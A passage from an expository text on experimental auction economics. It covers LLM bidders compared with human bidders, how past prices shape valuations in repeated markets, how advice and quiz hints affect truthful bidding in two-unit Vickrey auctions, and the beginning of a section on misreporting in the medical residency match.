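Running such experiments on software would be cheaper. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested five language models in seven auction settings and compared the models' bids with human results that they reconstructed from published summary figures. In second-price auctions, where people mostly overbid, three of the models mostly underbid, and GPT-5-mini, which was built for extended reasoning, bid its value. The three large models without extended reasoning ranked key formats as people do. They deviated further from theory in first-price than in second-price auctions and, where there were enough data to tell, further with sealed bids than on a clock. The smallest model's ranking was the opposite. Models like these could help a designer decide which formats to try on people first, but they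 can't show how far people's bids will deviate from their values, in which direction, or why.

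## Repeated markets in which past prices shift people's valuations

In experiments with induced values, practice can change only people's bids, but when people bid for a coffee mug, a chocolate bar or a gamble, practice can also change what they think the thing is worth. If their bids rise over ten rounds, it is hard to tell whether they are moving toward or away from what the thing is really worth to them.

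### Two accounts of what repetition does

The economist Charles Plott argued in 1996 that people come to understand what they want "through a process of reflection and practice". According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have stable underlying preferences, and market experience removes the mistakes in their early reports. If he is right, a researcher who wants to know what shoppers would pay for safer food should run the auction several times and trust the later rounds.

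Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, set against this the shaping hypothesis, in which someone with only a vague idea of what a thing is worth uses the last price as a cue. Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, writes the simplest version as an equation:

next bid = last bid + θ × (last price − last bid)

The number θ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the value a person names moves toward the last price they saw. If θ is 0.2, a person who last named £4 and then saw a price of £8 will name £4.80 next, and £5.44 after that if the price stays at £8.

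Both hypotheses can explain why people in the same market come to name similar amounts, but they predict different results across separate markets. If an experimenter randomly divides people into many groups that all trade the same thing, the groups' averages should stay roughly equal under the discovery hypothesis. Under the shaping hypothesis, they may drift apart because each group follows its own prices.

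Tufano tested this with 200 students in 32 markets of five or seven people. After tasting a mixture of vinegar and Lucozade, a glucose drink, the students named the payment they would require to drink 60 ml of it. Each market ran six times, and anyone who made a sale drank the mixture on the spot. In the first round, differences between markets accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in the amounts named, no more than chance would produce. By the sixth round, they accounted for 57 per cent. The experimenters had ranked everyone's amounts on a blackboard, so people may have been following one another as much as the price, but the discovery hypothesis does not predict that the markets would diverge in either case.

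### Which errors the market punishes

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) argue in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that if markets do help people discover their preferences, the most credible mechanism is market discipline, meaning that people correct the errors that have led to losses for them.

Many of these experiments use a median-price selling auction, a relative of the second-price auction. Each participant owns an item and states an ask, the amount they want for it. The middle ask becomes the price. Everyone who asked for less sells at that price, and everyone else keeps the item. A seller can push the price up only by asking so much that she no longer sells, so asking exactly what the item is worth to her is a dominant strategy.

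Suppose a seller values a lottery at 6 but asks 8. At a price of 9 she sells and gains 3, and at a price of 5 she keeps the lottery. A truthful ask would have led to the same result in both cases. Her high ask leaves her worse off only if the price falls between 6 and 8. At 7, for example, she keeps the lottery and forgoes a gain of 1. Asking too little leaves her worse off only if the price falls between her ask and her value. If she asks 4 and the price is 5, she sells the lottery for 1 less than it is worth to her.

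Both hypotheses predict that she will lower her ask after missing the sale at 7. Market discipline predicts that the ask will move toward her value, and shaping predicts that it will move toward the price. If the price is 9 instead, market discipline gives her no reason to change an ask of 8, but shaping predicts that she will raise it.

Even perfect market discipline would leave many reports untruthful because, as Loomes and colleagues point out, it acts only on people whose values lie close to the price. Once those people stop making costly errors, the price is about what truthful reports would have produced, but everyone else may still be asking far too much or too little. That is good enough for finding a price, but a researcher who uses the auction to measure what each person would pay needs every report to be accurate.

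### Changing valuations with uninformative prices

Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, tested whether past prices shifted people's valuations when market discipline could not operate, then introduced market discipline to see how much of the shift it corrected. They recruited 204 students at the University of East Anglia, most of whom took part in three median-price selling auctions of eight rounds each. Participants traded lotteries in groups of five or seven. After each round, they learned the price and whether they had sold. A random draw at the end decided which round counted for payment, and only then did anyone still holding that round's lottery learn what it paid.

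In one of the three auctions, the researchers manipulated people's expectations of the price. Everyone owned a lottery that paid £50 with a probability of 5 per cent and £1 otherwise, which is worth £3.45 on average. Before the first round, participants predicted the price in another group, so nobody could make their own prediction come true by misreporting. They chose one of five ranges on a form. One version listed the ranges downwards from "£20 or more", with £10 to £14.90 in the middle, and the other listed them upwards from £1, with £3.10 to £4 in the middle. Both versions covered every possible price.

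The form strongly affected the predictions, which averaged £12.11 with the high ranges and £6.72 with the low ones. It also affected what people asked for their own lotteries in the first round, when the median ask was £10.05 with the high ranges and £5.40 with the low ones. Nobody had yet seen a market price or made a costly mistake, so market discipline cannot have caused the difference.

In the other two auctions, the misleading prices came from trading itself. Isoni and colleagues used a low-value lottery, which had an 80 per cent chance of paying £2 and otherwise paid £9, and a high-value lottery, which had an 80 per cent chance of paying £14 and otherwise paid £7. They put owners of both in the same market, along with one person whose lottery paid £7 or £9 with equal probability. The experimenters did not tell participants what the others owned. The software rejected asks below a lottery's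 smaller prize or above its larger one, so only owners of the low-value lottery could ask for less than £7, and only owners of the high-value lottery could ask for more than £9. Neither group had a majority, so the middle ask always fell between £7 and £9.

This price was high for a lottery worth £3.40 on average. Someone who valued it at £3.50 could ask as much as £6 and still sell for about £7.70, so they lost no money by asking too much. Owners of the high-value lottery, worth £12.60 on average, faced a price so low that they could reduce their asks a long way without selling. Over the first seven rounds, 93 per cent of the low-value owners sold at least six times and 97 per cent of the high-value owners sold at most once, so market discipline had almost no opportunity to correct their asks.

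The asks moved towards the price anyway. Over eight rounds, the average ask for the low-value lottery rose from £4.64 to £5.67. In control markets, where all five traders owned the same lottery, the average ask for it fell from £4.25 to £3.83. The average ask for the high-value lottery fell from £10.91 to about £10, but only from £11.17 to £10.97 in the control markets.

The researchers then regrouped the traders so that everyone in a market owned the same lottery. About three-fifths of the low-value owners could no longer sell at a given price, and asking too much could now lose them a worthwhile sale. Under the discovery hypothesis, this market discipline should have made prices converge on those in the control markets. Prices should also have converged in the auction with the prediction forms, because it had ordinary market discipline from the start, even though the two forms had pushed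 prices apart.

| Market | Average price, round 1 | Average price, round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| £50 lottery, high ranges on the form | £10.19 | £6.33 |
| £50 lottery, low ranges on the form | £6.90 | £4.38 |
| Low-value lottery, after eight rounds of high prices | £5.53 | £4.42 |
| Low-value lottery, control | £4.15 | £3.68 |
| High-value lottery, after eight rounds of low prices | £10.55 | £10.33 |
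| High-value lottery, control | £11.46 | £10.93 |

All three differences shrank, but none disappeared. More than half of the first-round difference remained after eight rounds for the £50 lottery and the low-value lottery. The evidence is strong that uninformative prices move people's asks, but more mixed that the effect lasts. The final difference is clear for the £50 lottery, but for the other two, with 12 markets on each side, it is statistically significant only when tested in the direction the researchers had predicted.

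Individual traders' behaviour adds to the case. After the regrouping, low-value owners who were still selling had no reason to change their asks, even if they were asking too much. But they raised their asks more than twice as often as they lowered them.

### Why the correction stops early

Isoni and colleagues suggest that people know their own values only roughly. Suppose a seller feels that a lottery is worth between £4 and £6. If she asks £8 and the price is £7, she knows that she has missed a good sale and will ask for less next time. If she asks £5.50 and the price is £5, she cannot tell whether she has made a mistake, so she has no reason to change her ask. Sellers therefore correct their asks only until the price is back in the range that people find reasonable. Earlier cues can determine where in that range it settles.

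This account also fits the regrouping, when low-value owners cut their average ask from £5.67 to £5.35 after hearing that they were joining a new group but before seeing any prices there. They seem to have had some sense that they had been asking too much. If people invented a value whenever someone asked for one, these owners would have had no value of their own to go back to.

High prices pulled asks up more than low prices pulled them down. One possible reason is that people dislike selling for less than the going rate. Someone who would otherwise sell a lottery for £3.50, but who expects a price of £7.70, may turn down £5 because she would feel short-changed. Her ask is then an honest report of a preference that depends on the expected price, so there is no error to correct. Another possible reason is that sellers who were getting a high price raised their asks because they believed this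 would keep it high. They would then have misunderstood the rule, and a better explanation of the auction might correct that. The experiment does not show how much of the drift came from each.

### The gap between buying and selling values

People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, often by more than standard theory can explain. The usual explanation is loss aversion. In several experiments with repeated second-price auctions, this gap shrank over the rounds. Many economists took that as a sign that people were discovering their preferences.

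However, the second-price rule alone can close the gap between buyers' and sellers' values. If ten buyers bid £1, £2 and so on up to £10, the announced price is the second-highest bid, £9, which is above eight of the ten bids. If ten sellers ask the same ten amounts, the announced price is the second-lowest ask, £2, which is below eight of the ten asks. When people move towards the announced price, most buyers raise their bids and most sellers lower their asks, so the gap narrows even if nobody has learned anything about their own preferences.

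Knetsch, Tang and Thaler (2002), in *The Endowment Effect and Repeated Market Trials*, tested this by having groups of ten trade coffee mugs at either the second price or the ninth. Under the ninth-price rule, the buyers in the example would see a price of £2 and the sellers a price of £9. Truthful reporting is equally good under both rules, so the choice of rule should not have mattered to anyone who knew what a mug was worth to them. Loomes and colleagues report that buying values rose and selling values fell under the second-price rule, as in the earlier experiments, but buying values fell and selling values rose under the ninth-price rule. Repeated trading could therefore narrow or widen the gap between buying and selling values, depending on which price people saw.

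This does not rule out discovery altogether. In a median-price auction the price is in the middle of the bids, so drifting towards it should not push buyers up and sellers down. Yet the gap narrowed there too in the 2003 experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, and their 2007 experiment, designed to control for shaping, confirmed the result. In the field, the gap among sports-card traders is smallest for the most experienced, although people who take up trading may have been different to begin with. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List addressed that problem by giving participants the experience himself, and found that market experience alone could eliminate the gap.

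Whether the gap closes also depends on what else people see. Lindsay (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Experience on Loss Aversion*, ran repeated markets in which people bought and sold lotteries. The gap narrowed when the lotteries stayed unresolved during trading, but persisted when people learned after every round whether the lottery had paid. In another of Lindsay's experiments, the gap persisted when some traders knew more about the lottery than others. That can be sensible, since a better-informed seller may be selling a bad lottery. But when the experiment switched between equal and unequal information, people did not adjust at once, which suggests they were following rules of thumb.

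### When experience creates a new inconsistency

If experience reveals people's true preferences, it should make their answers consistent with each other. A common test uses two bets with similar average payoffs. *Repeated Rounds with Price Feedback in Experimental Auction Valuation* (Corrigan, Drichoutis and colleagues, 2011) uses a safe bet with an 80 per cent chance of winning €3 and a long shot with a 24 per cent chance of winning €12. Losing either bet costs €1. Many people choose the safe bet when asked to pick one but put a higher price on the long shot, which economists call a preference reversal. The opposite pattern, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet, is much less common.

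An experiment by Cox and Grether (1996) found fewer preference reversals of the usual kind as a second-price selling auction went on. Loomes and colleagues observe that shaping could also produce this result. The second-lowest ask is a low price, so it lowers people's asks. It should lower asks for the long shot the most, because people are less sure what a long shot is worth. In Loomes and colleagues' own experiment, which controlled for shaping, repetition did not make preference reversals fade.

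Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, kept the auctions going for longer. "Just enough" exposure to the market eliminated the usual reversals. With continued exposure, the opposite reversal appeared, as people began to price the long shot too low compared with their own choices. An experimenter who stopped when the usual reversals had disappeared would have wrongly concluded that market experience had made people consistent.

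Braga and colleagues found little sign that people followed earlier prices, and strong evidence that they cut their bids after a bad outcome. Such cuts can easily go too far. The long shot in the example loses about three times in four, so most people who buy it are disappointed, and a bidder who lowers her bid after each disappointment will keep lowering it after she has reached her true value. Lindsay's result supports this, since the inconsistency there also persisted when people saw their lotteries resolved every round. These findings count against any claim that prices cause all drift in repeated markets. They also count against the discovery hypothesis, because a person who had found her true preference would have no reason to move past it.

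### Whether following prices is sensible

It is often reasonable to let a price influence what one would pay or accept, because people can learn something relevant from it. If others bid a lot for an unfamiliar wine, they may know that it is good. A buyer who plans to resell a painting cares what others would pay for it, and someone selling a bicycle should not accept less than a nearby shop would offer.

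Some of the early evidence is consistent with this reply. As Corrigan and colleagues recount, List and Shogren (1999) found that a $1 higher posted price was associated with a median bid only eight cents higher for unfamiliar goods. They found no effect for familiar goods, and giving people other information about the goods weakened the link. Sensible people would behave roughly this way if they were using prices to judge quality. But Lusk and Shogren (2007) found that bids for different grades of meat rose together over the rounds, while the differences between grades stayed about the same. We would expect those differences to change if people had been inferring quality from prices.

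Bids and prices may also move together even if prices don't influence bids, since the bidders themselves produce the prices. To rule this out, Corrigan and Rousu (2006) planted bidders instructed to bid unusually high. Over ten rounds, the average bid for a chocolate bar rose by 96 per cent in auctions with planted bidders and by 3 per cent in those without. Most people know what a chocolate bar tastes like and what shops charge for it, so they had little to learn from the price. But the competition itself may have led some of them to bid more.

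The lottery and drink experiments were designed to exclude rational learning. The lotteries of Isoni and colleagues existed only in the laboratory, so nobody could resell them or compare them with a shop price. Participants saw the prizes and their chances on the screen, so there was no hidden quality to infer. They also could not learn how much they themselves disliked risk from another person's ask. Tufano's participants knew how the drink tasted and had to swallow it immediately.

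The reply still holds in one form, since a person who finds it hard to work out how she feels about a 5 per cent chance of £50 might treat other people's asks as a second opinion on its value. Most participants in the mixed markets probably did not realise that others owned quite different lotteries, which would have made the price look more relevant than it was. Isoni and colleagues say they were testing whether shaping occurs and leave aside whether it is rational. Even if it is, people ended up with different valuations because they had seen different prices, and the auctions recorded those valuations as their preferences.

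### Explanations, warnings and hidden prices

None of these experiments compared people who were warned about the influence of earlier prices with people who were not. The closest thing to a warning was in Isoni and colleagues' instructions, which stressed that answers were strictly personal and should reflect participants' own evaluations of their own lotteries. Asks still drifted, and because every participant received these instructions, it is unclear whether they reduced the drift.

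Cherry and Shogren (2007), whose work Loomes and colleagues describe, changed people's valuations with a different kind of lesson. They used hypothetical examples to teach people how a trader could take money from anyone whose choices and valuations were inconsistent. Participants became more consistent, mainly by lowering their valuations of long shots. So an explanation can change valuations, at least when it shows people how an inconsistency could lose them money. Drift towards past prices doesn't harm anyone as obviously, and it is less clear what people should be told about it.

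Training bidders in the auction rule is a less promising remedy. Corrigan and colleagues, who had disagreed about whether to post prices between rounds, designed experiments together to settle the question. In one, 71 students in Athens bid for lotteries over ten rounds. Some received only basic instructions, while others also saw a worked example of why truthful bidding is in a bidder's interest, took a test and played extra practice rounds for real products. The training had no clear effect on preference reversals, which fits the idea that a better explanation of the rule does not help people who misjudge what an item is worth to them.

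The same experiment varied whether people saw the price after each round. Those who did were more likely to reverse their preferences in the early rounds, but by round ten the difference had almost disappeared. Some of the difference was already present in round one, before anyone had seen a price. Corrigan and colleagues suggest that knowing they would see prices encouraged people to bid strategically at first. But each combination of training and price feedback had only one group of 17 or 18 people, so the groups may have differed from the start.

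In their second set of experiments, the researchers used induced values and told all participants that truthful bidding was in their best interest. When the researchers posted prices, average errors grew over the rounds. By round ten, bids were an estimated 84 cents further from value with posted prices than without them in auctions with values of up to $5, and 74 cents further in auctions with values of up to $15. Posted prices made little difference to the median error in later rounds, so a minority of bidders must account for most of the increase in average error.

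Since the values were fixed, the posted prices distorted bids, not valuations. The team attributes this to some mixture of anchoring on the price, wanting to win, and losing interest after seeing no chance of winning. The same things may happen when people bid for mugs and lotteries, so some apparent changes in valuation there could be careless or competitive bids.

Corrigan and colleagues recommend running several rounds and keeping prices hidden. In auctions with values of up to $5, errors shrank by about three cents a round when people did not see prices, so repetition seems to have helped without price feedback. In the auctions with higher values, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

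Hiding prices removes the cue but also removes market discipline, so the seller who values a lottery at 6 and asks 8 will never learn that she missed a sale at 7. It also does nothing about the expectations people bring with them, and the prediction forms changed asks before any trading. For researchers who still want to show prices, the team suggests a median-price auction, which avoids the steady upward push on bids in a second-price auction because the price does not come only from the top of the range. But it does not stop people from following the price, since the markets that drifted apart in Tufano's experiment and those that kept their distorted prices in East Anglia all used the median.

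## Advice and hints in a two-unit Vickrey auction

Training in the auction rule did little to help the Athens students, who had to judge for themselves what a lottery was worth. Two experiments at Osaka University tested whether an explanation can correct bids when the experimenter assigns the values, so that participants only have to decide what to bid. In one, the experimenters told participants that truthful bidding was best. In the other, participants took a quiz from which they could work this out.

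Both experiments used a Vickrey auction with two identical units. It is harder to understand than the single-item version, and the researchers expected the effects of an explanation to be easier to see there.

### What each unit costs

Three bidders each have a value for one unit and a lower value for a second. They submit a bid for each unit, and the two highest of the six bids win. A bidder who wins one unit pays the highest losing bid from the other bidders, and a bidder who wins both pays the sum of the others' two highest bids.

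Suppose the three bidders' values, in yen, are (800, 200), (600, 400) and (910, 500). If everyone bids truthfully, the bids of 910 and 800 win, so bidders 1 and 3 get one unit each. The highest losing bid is bidder 2's 600, so each winner pays 600. Bidder 1 gains 200 and bidder 3 gains 310. If bidder 2 raises her first bid from 600 to 850, she takes the unit that bidder 1 would have won, pays 800 for it and loses 200.

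Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy because a bidder's own bids never change the prices she faces. Bidder 3's rivals bid 800, 600, 400 and 200. She has to outbid the 600 to win one unit and the 800 to win a second, so her first unit costs 600 and her second costs 800, whatever she bids. She should buy the first, which is worth 910 to her, but not the second, which is worth only 500, and she gets this result by bidding those two values.

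Overbidding for a second unit can lower a bidder's profit without causing a visible loss. If bidder 3 bids 850 for her second unit, she wins both units and pays 1,400 for what is worth 1,410 to her. She sees a profit of 10, but truthful bids would have earned her 310.

### Advice, and whether people merely obeyed it

Masuda, Mikami and colleagues (2020), in *The net effect of advice on strategy-proof mechanisms*, ran this auction with 111 students over 25 paid rounds, with new groups each round. Everyone first took a quiz on the rules and heard the answers. The experimenter then gave 63 of the students a sheet of advice and read it aloud. According to the sheet, they could maximise their earnings by bidding their values, whatever others bid. They were also asked to consider whether this was true and were free to ignore the advice.

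The share of truthful bids was 20.6 per cent without advice and 46.9 per cent with it. Overbids made up 63 per cent of bids without advice and 45 per cent with it, while underbids made up 16 and 8 per cent. The difference in truthful bidding was present in the first paid round, when the rates were 18.8 and 46.8 per cent. Practice added little in either group. Between the first 13 rounds and the last 12, the truthful rate rose from 18.5 to 22.8 per cent without advice and from 46.7 to 47.2 per cent with it.

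Some participants may have bid their values only because the experimenter seemed to want them to. To measure this, Masuda and colleagues gave the same advice sheet to 69 of 141 students in a pay-your-bid auction. The advice is wrong there because winners who bid their values make no profit, so any increase in truthful bidding should come from obedience. The rate rose from 5.8 to 8.3 per cent. The researchers subtract this 2.5-point increase from the 26.3-point increase in the Vickrey auction and treat the remaining 23.8 points as the net effect of the advice.

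This subtraction probably removes too little. Participants in the pay-your-bid auction could easily see that the advice was wrong, while those in the Vickrey auction found it harder to judge and may have followed it on trust. Wrong advice can have a large effect when people find a rule hard to understand. In the school-choice experiment in *Lying through Their Teeth* (Guillen and Hing, 2013), more than 80 per cent of people were truthful without advice, but only 35 per cent were after wrong advice. Correct advice also lowered the rate, so these participants were not simply doing as they were told. A stricter test of obedience would be to recommend overbidding in the Vickrey auction itself, which neither Osaka experiment did.

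Masuda and colleagues also asked participants whether they had believed the advice (*Online Appendix*, 2021). In the Vickrey auction, 41 of the 63 advised students said they had, compared with 4 of 69 in the pay-your-bid auction. Vickrey students who believed the advice bid truthfully 60.2 per cent of the time, compared with 22.2 per cent for those who never believed it, which was about the same as for students who had received no advice. The researchers conclude that the advice worked because students believed it, not because they were obeying it.

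But people can believe a claim without understanding why it is true, and students who had bid truthfully for other reasons may have been more willing to say they believed the advice. The students' answers also fit poorly with their bids. Fourteen said they had come to believe the advice during the paid rounds, yet the rate of truthful bidding hardly rose over those rounds.

### Advice in an auction with a rising price

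Masuda and colleagues also tested advice in the Ausubel auction, a rising-price counterpart of the two-unit Vickrey auction. As the price rises, bidders reduce the number of units they ask for. A bidder secures a unit at the current price once her rivals together want fewer units than are available. With the values above, bidder 1 stops asking for a second unit at 200, bidder 2 at 400 and bidder 3 at 500. When bidder 2 drops out at 600, the other two secure one unit each at that price, as in the sealed-bid version.

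This auction is not strategy-proof when bidders can see each other drop out, because rivals may react to what they see. Truthful bidding is still best for each bidder if the others also bid truthfully. The researchers adapted the advice to the new format and gave it to 54 of another 111 students.

As in the Berlin clock experiment, the fair comparison leaves out winning bids. Among losing bids, advice raised the truthful rate from 30.5 to 38.9 per cent in the Ausubel auction and from 24.0 to 55.0 per cent in the Vickrey auction. Without advice, the rising price therefore gave better results than sealed bids, but advice reversed the order. With practice, the advised students' truthful rate in the Ausubel auction rose from 33.9 per cent in the first 13 rounds to 44.3 per cent in the last 12, compared with a rise from 29.5 to 31.7 per cent without advice.

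The rates are low partly because the measure was strict. The price rose by 10 yen every two seconds, and a student who clicked one step late counted as untruthful. When the researchers accepted any exit within 120 yen of the student's value, the rate was about 70 per cent both with and without advice. The advice seems to have made students' exits more exact without correcting their larger errors.

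The main tests treat each bid as a separate observation, although bids from the same person are closely related, so the results look more precise than they are. This is unlikely to matter for the 26-point effect in the Vickrey auction, but the small increases in the other two auctions are less certain. In the May 2021 version, rank tests of those increases gave p-values of 0.066 and 0.061, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

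### A quiz that lets people find the answer

Serizawa, who had worked on the advice experiment, later tried to improve people's understanding without giving them advice. In *Toward an Understanding of Dominated Bidding in a Vickrey Auction Experiment*, Serizawa, Shimada and Tse (2024, last revised June 2026) recruited 184 students for 20 paid rounds. The students first took a ten-question quiz on the rules, earning 100 yen for each correct answer. Every group averaged between 9.5 and 9.8, and the researchers then explained the answers, so nearly everyone knew how the auction computed winners and payments before bidding began.

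The students then took one of two further quizzes. In the version with hints, they imagined having values of 700 and 400 and worked out what six pairs of bids would earn against different rivals. The correct calculations give these earnings in yen:

| Bids for first and second unit | Rivals bid 380, 300, 300, 250 | Rivals bid 750, 650, 450, 300 | Rivals bid 800, 750, 660, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900, 820 | 420 | −300 | −450 |
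| 780, 500 | 420 | 50 | −50 |
| 700, 400 (truthful) | 420 | 50 | 0 |
| 660, 200 | 400 | 50 | 0 |
| 400, 390 | 420 | 0 | 0 |
| 310, 200 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

The last question was which pair of bids did best in all three cases, and only the truthful pair did. In the version without hints, students saw the same six pairs but never received values that matched one of them. They answered only whether bids would make a profit, break even or lose money, so they also learned that overbidding can lose money, but not that truthful bidding is always safe.

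Nobody told the hint group to bid their values in the auction, so obedience is a weaker explanation here than in the advice experiment. It is still possible, because the researchers handed out the correct answers and played a recorded explanation. A student who had not followed the reasoning could have noticed that the truthful pair was the right answer and copied it.

The researchers also had about half of the students bid against other students and the rest against two robots, whose bids the computer drew at random from a known range. Students had no reason to spite a robot, collude with it or try to guess its strategy. If such motives were the main cause of untruthful bids, most of those bids should have disappeared when students faced robots.

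| Students | Rivals | Truthful bids, quiz without hints | Truthful bids, quiz with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Human | 25.4% | 48.9% |
| All | Robot | 33.3% | 61.7% |
| Perfect score on second quiz | Human | 24.9% | 52.2% |
| Perfect score on second quiz | Robot | 33.9% | 75.1% |
| Imperfect score on second quiz | Human | 28.2% | 41.8% |
| Imperfect score on second quiz | Robot | 25.0% | 16.6% |

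The hints raised truthful bidding by 23.5 percentage points against humans and 28.5 points against robots. Without them, about three-quarters of bids against humans and two-thirds against robots were untruthful, even though the students knew the rules. This is good evidence that many people can work out the outcome of any given set of bids and still not see how they should bid.

Robot rivals made less difference. Without hints, the truthful rate was 8 points higher against robots than against humans, and with hints it was 13 points higher, but both differences could be due to chance. Among students who got a perfect score on the hint quiz, the difference was 23 points and statistically significant. Human rivals may therefore matter more once people understand their best bid, perhaps because some then deliberately bid something else. But students with imperfect scores on that quiz did worse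 against robots, and the effect of robots was not significant in regressions covering everyone.

As in the advice experiment, the hints worked immediately and practice added little. In the first round, 50.0 per cent of bids against humans were truthful with hints and 25.0 per cent without. No group as a whole changed significantly between the first ten rounds and the last ten, but among students who had perfect hint-quiz scores and faced robots, the share of truthful bids rose from 73.2 to 77.0 per cent. Serizawa and colleagues suggest that people begin to learn from experience only once they understand why truth is best. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the gain was only 3.8 percentage points and appeared in one of several subgroups.

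### What the quiz scores can prove

The 75.1 per cent figure suggests that most people bid truthfully once they understand the auction. However, the researchers chose which quiz each student took but had no control over the scores. Students who got every answer right may also have been more careful or better at reasoning, and might have bid more truthfully even without hints.

About half of the students had taken a short reasoning test in another study. Their reasoning scores correlated with their scores on the hint quiz (0.37) but not with their scores on the quiz without hints. Fewer students got a perfect score on the hint quiz (73 per cent) than on the other version (89 per cent). The perfect scorers on the hint quiz are therefore a more select group than the perfect scorers they are compared with.

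A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Of the students who faced robots and took the hint quiz, 77 per cent had perfect scores. Suppose the same share of those who took the other quiz would have had perfect scores on the hint quiz. Even if these students had made all of their group's truthful bids, they would have bid truthfully only 43 per cent of the time (33.3 divided by 0.77), far below the 75.1 per cent that perfect scorers reached with hints. For human rivals, the same calculation gives 37 per cent, compared with 52.2 per cent.

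So unless the groups differed by chance, ability alone cannot account for the high rates among perfect scorers, and the hints must have helped many of them. But the scores do not show that the other students would have done as well if someone had taught them until they got everything right.

### Smaller errors, but little extra money

A count of exactly truthful bids does not measure how far off the other bids were. Against humans, the hints roughly halved the average distance between bid and value, from 97 to 50 yen. Against robots, the distance fell from 77 to 48 yen, but this drop was not statistically significant. Among students who received hints and bid against robots, those with perfect scores on the hint quiz missed their values by 24 yen on average, while the eleven with imperfect scores missed by 132 yen.

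Most students either bid truthfully nearly all the time or hardly ever did. Against robots, the hints raised the share who were truthful in at least 80 per cent of their bids from 21 to 54 per cent, and lowered the share who were truthful in less than 20 per cent from 56 to 33 per cent. The hints thus seem to have changed some students' whole approach to bidding and had little effect on others.

The effect on the auction's results was much smaller. Efficiency here is the value of the units to the people who won them, divided by the highest total value any allocation could have achieved. Against humans, efficiency rose from 98.4 to 99.2 per cent with hints. In the experiment by Masuda and colleagues, it rose from 96.7 to 97.7 per cent with advice, mostly because of the early rounds. There was little room for improvement, since untruthful bids often give the units to the same people as truthful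 bids would.

Students earned little more with the hints. Average earnings per round rose from 143 to 152 yen against humans and from 155 to 158 yen against robots, and neither change was distinguishable from chance. Advice had a somewhat larger effect in the earlier experiment, where earnings rose from 122 to 137 yen. The small change in earnings from doubling the rate of truthful bids helps explain why people learned so little from practice alone.

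### Who still bids untruthfully

Serizawa and colleagues gave two more groups, 82 students in all, the hint quiz and then the advice Masuda and colleagues had used. The truthful rate was 57.6 per cent against humans and 74.8 per cent against robots, 9 and 13 points higher than with hints alone. Neither increase was statistically significant. Students with perfect scores on the hint quiz gained less than 5 points from the advice, probably because they already knew its content. Among those with imperfect scores who faced robots, the rate rose from 16.6 to 51.1 per cent, though this compares only eleven people with seven.

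In the earlier experiment, advice had most helped the students with perfect quiz scores, but the quizzes tested different things. Knowing the rules may help people see that the advice is right, while people who have already worked out that truthful reporting is best don't need it.

Some people may have understood the auction but not cared about earning the most. In a survey afterwards, between a quarter and a third of the students in each of the four original groups said that they had tried to raise their chance of winning rather than their earnings. Of those bidding against humans, 29 per cent said that they had overbid for this reason, both with and without hints. At most 5 per cent in any group said that they had wanted to reduce other people's earnings. Kagel and Levin doubted that pleasure in winning explains overbidding, and these answers give some reason to reconsider that explanation.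 But people who can't otherwise explain their bids may also say that they wanted to win.

### Advice from the organiser of a real allocation

Outside the laboratory, advice usually comes from whoever runs the mechanism. Guillen and Hakimov (2018), in *The effectiveness of top-down advice in strategy-proof mechanisms*, studied such a case with first-year economics students. They asked the students which of three essay topics they would most like to write about, and most named the same one. They then used top trading cycles to divide the students equally among the topics, so many could not have their favourite. The topics were real assignments, so the students had their own preferences and the researchers did not need to induce values. The researchers could compare the students' later rankings with their earlier answers to check whether the rankings were truthful.

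One group read a description of how the mechanism worked, a second read only that it was strategy-proof, and a third read both. Describing the mechanism reduced truthful reporting, while stating that it was strategy-proof increased truthful reporting. An earlier version of the paper, *How to get truthful reporting in matching markets*, reports that both effects were significant.

The experiment included no false advice, so obedience may have played a part, especially if the students thought the statement came from their teachers. But obedience would not explain why describing the mechanism lowered truthful reporting. Perhaps the details led students to look for ways to outwit it.

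We can't tell from the Osaka experiments whether detailed rules also do harm in an auction, because all the participants studied the rules before receiving any advice or hints. But the experiments show that people who know the rules in detail can still benefit from learning that truthful bidding is best.

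## Misreporting among medical students after the residency match

Final-year medical students in the United States know their mechanism much better than the students in Osaka, who had learned their auction's rules only shortly before bidding. They rank hospital training programmes in the National Resident Matching Program, which uses a form of deferred acceptance, and most get advice first because the result decides where they start their careers. Two researchers gave such students a small paid version of the same task days after the students had submitted their real lists, and nearly a quarter still misreported.

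### Why many misreports cost nothing

In deferred acceptance, each school holds its best proposals so far, and rejected applicants move down their lists until the rejections stop.

Suppose schools A, B and C have one place each. Ana and Ben prefer A, then B, then C, while Cy prefers B, then A, then C. School A's order of priority is Ana, Ben, Cy, and school B's is Ana, Cy, Ben. If everyone ranks truthfully, Ana and Ben propose to A, which keeps Ana. Ben then proposes to B, which prefers Cy, so Ben ends up at C.

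If Ana lists B first instead, B keeps her and rejects Cy. Cy proposes to A, which is holding Ben and prefers him to Cy, so Cy goes to C. Ana is now at B, although A would have taken her.

If B's order of priority is instead Cy, Ana, Ben, and Ana again lists B first, B rejects her because it prefers Cy. She then proposes to A, which prefers her to Ben, and she gets the place that a truthful list would have given her.

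| B's priority | Ana's list | Ana gets | Ben gets | Cy gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Cy, Ben | A, B, C (truthful) | A | C | B |
| Ana, Cy, Ben | B, A, C | B | A | C |
| Cy, Ana, Ben | A, B, C (truthful) | A | C | B |
| Cy, Ana, Ben | B, A, C | A | C | B |

Ana made the same mistake both times, but it hurt her only when B was willing to take her. If the other two are truthful, Ben ends up at C under either order of priority, whatever list he submits, so he has even less to lose by misreporting.

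Ana would also learn little from her results. If misreporting loses her a place at A, she gets the school at the top of her list, which looks like a success. She gets her real favourite when misreporting does no harm, and may then think that it helped.

### A paid match for medical students

Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, recruited students through 25 American medical schools. The schools sent the invitation after the deadline for submitting lists in the 2017 match but before the results came out. The analysis covers 1,714 students, about half of those invited.

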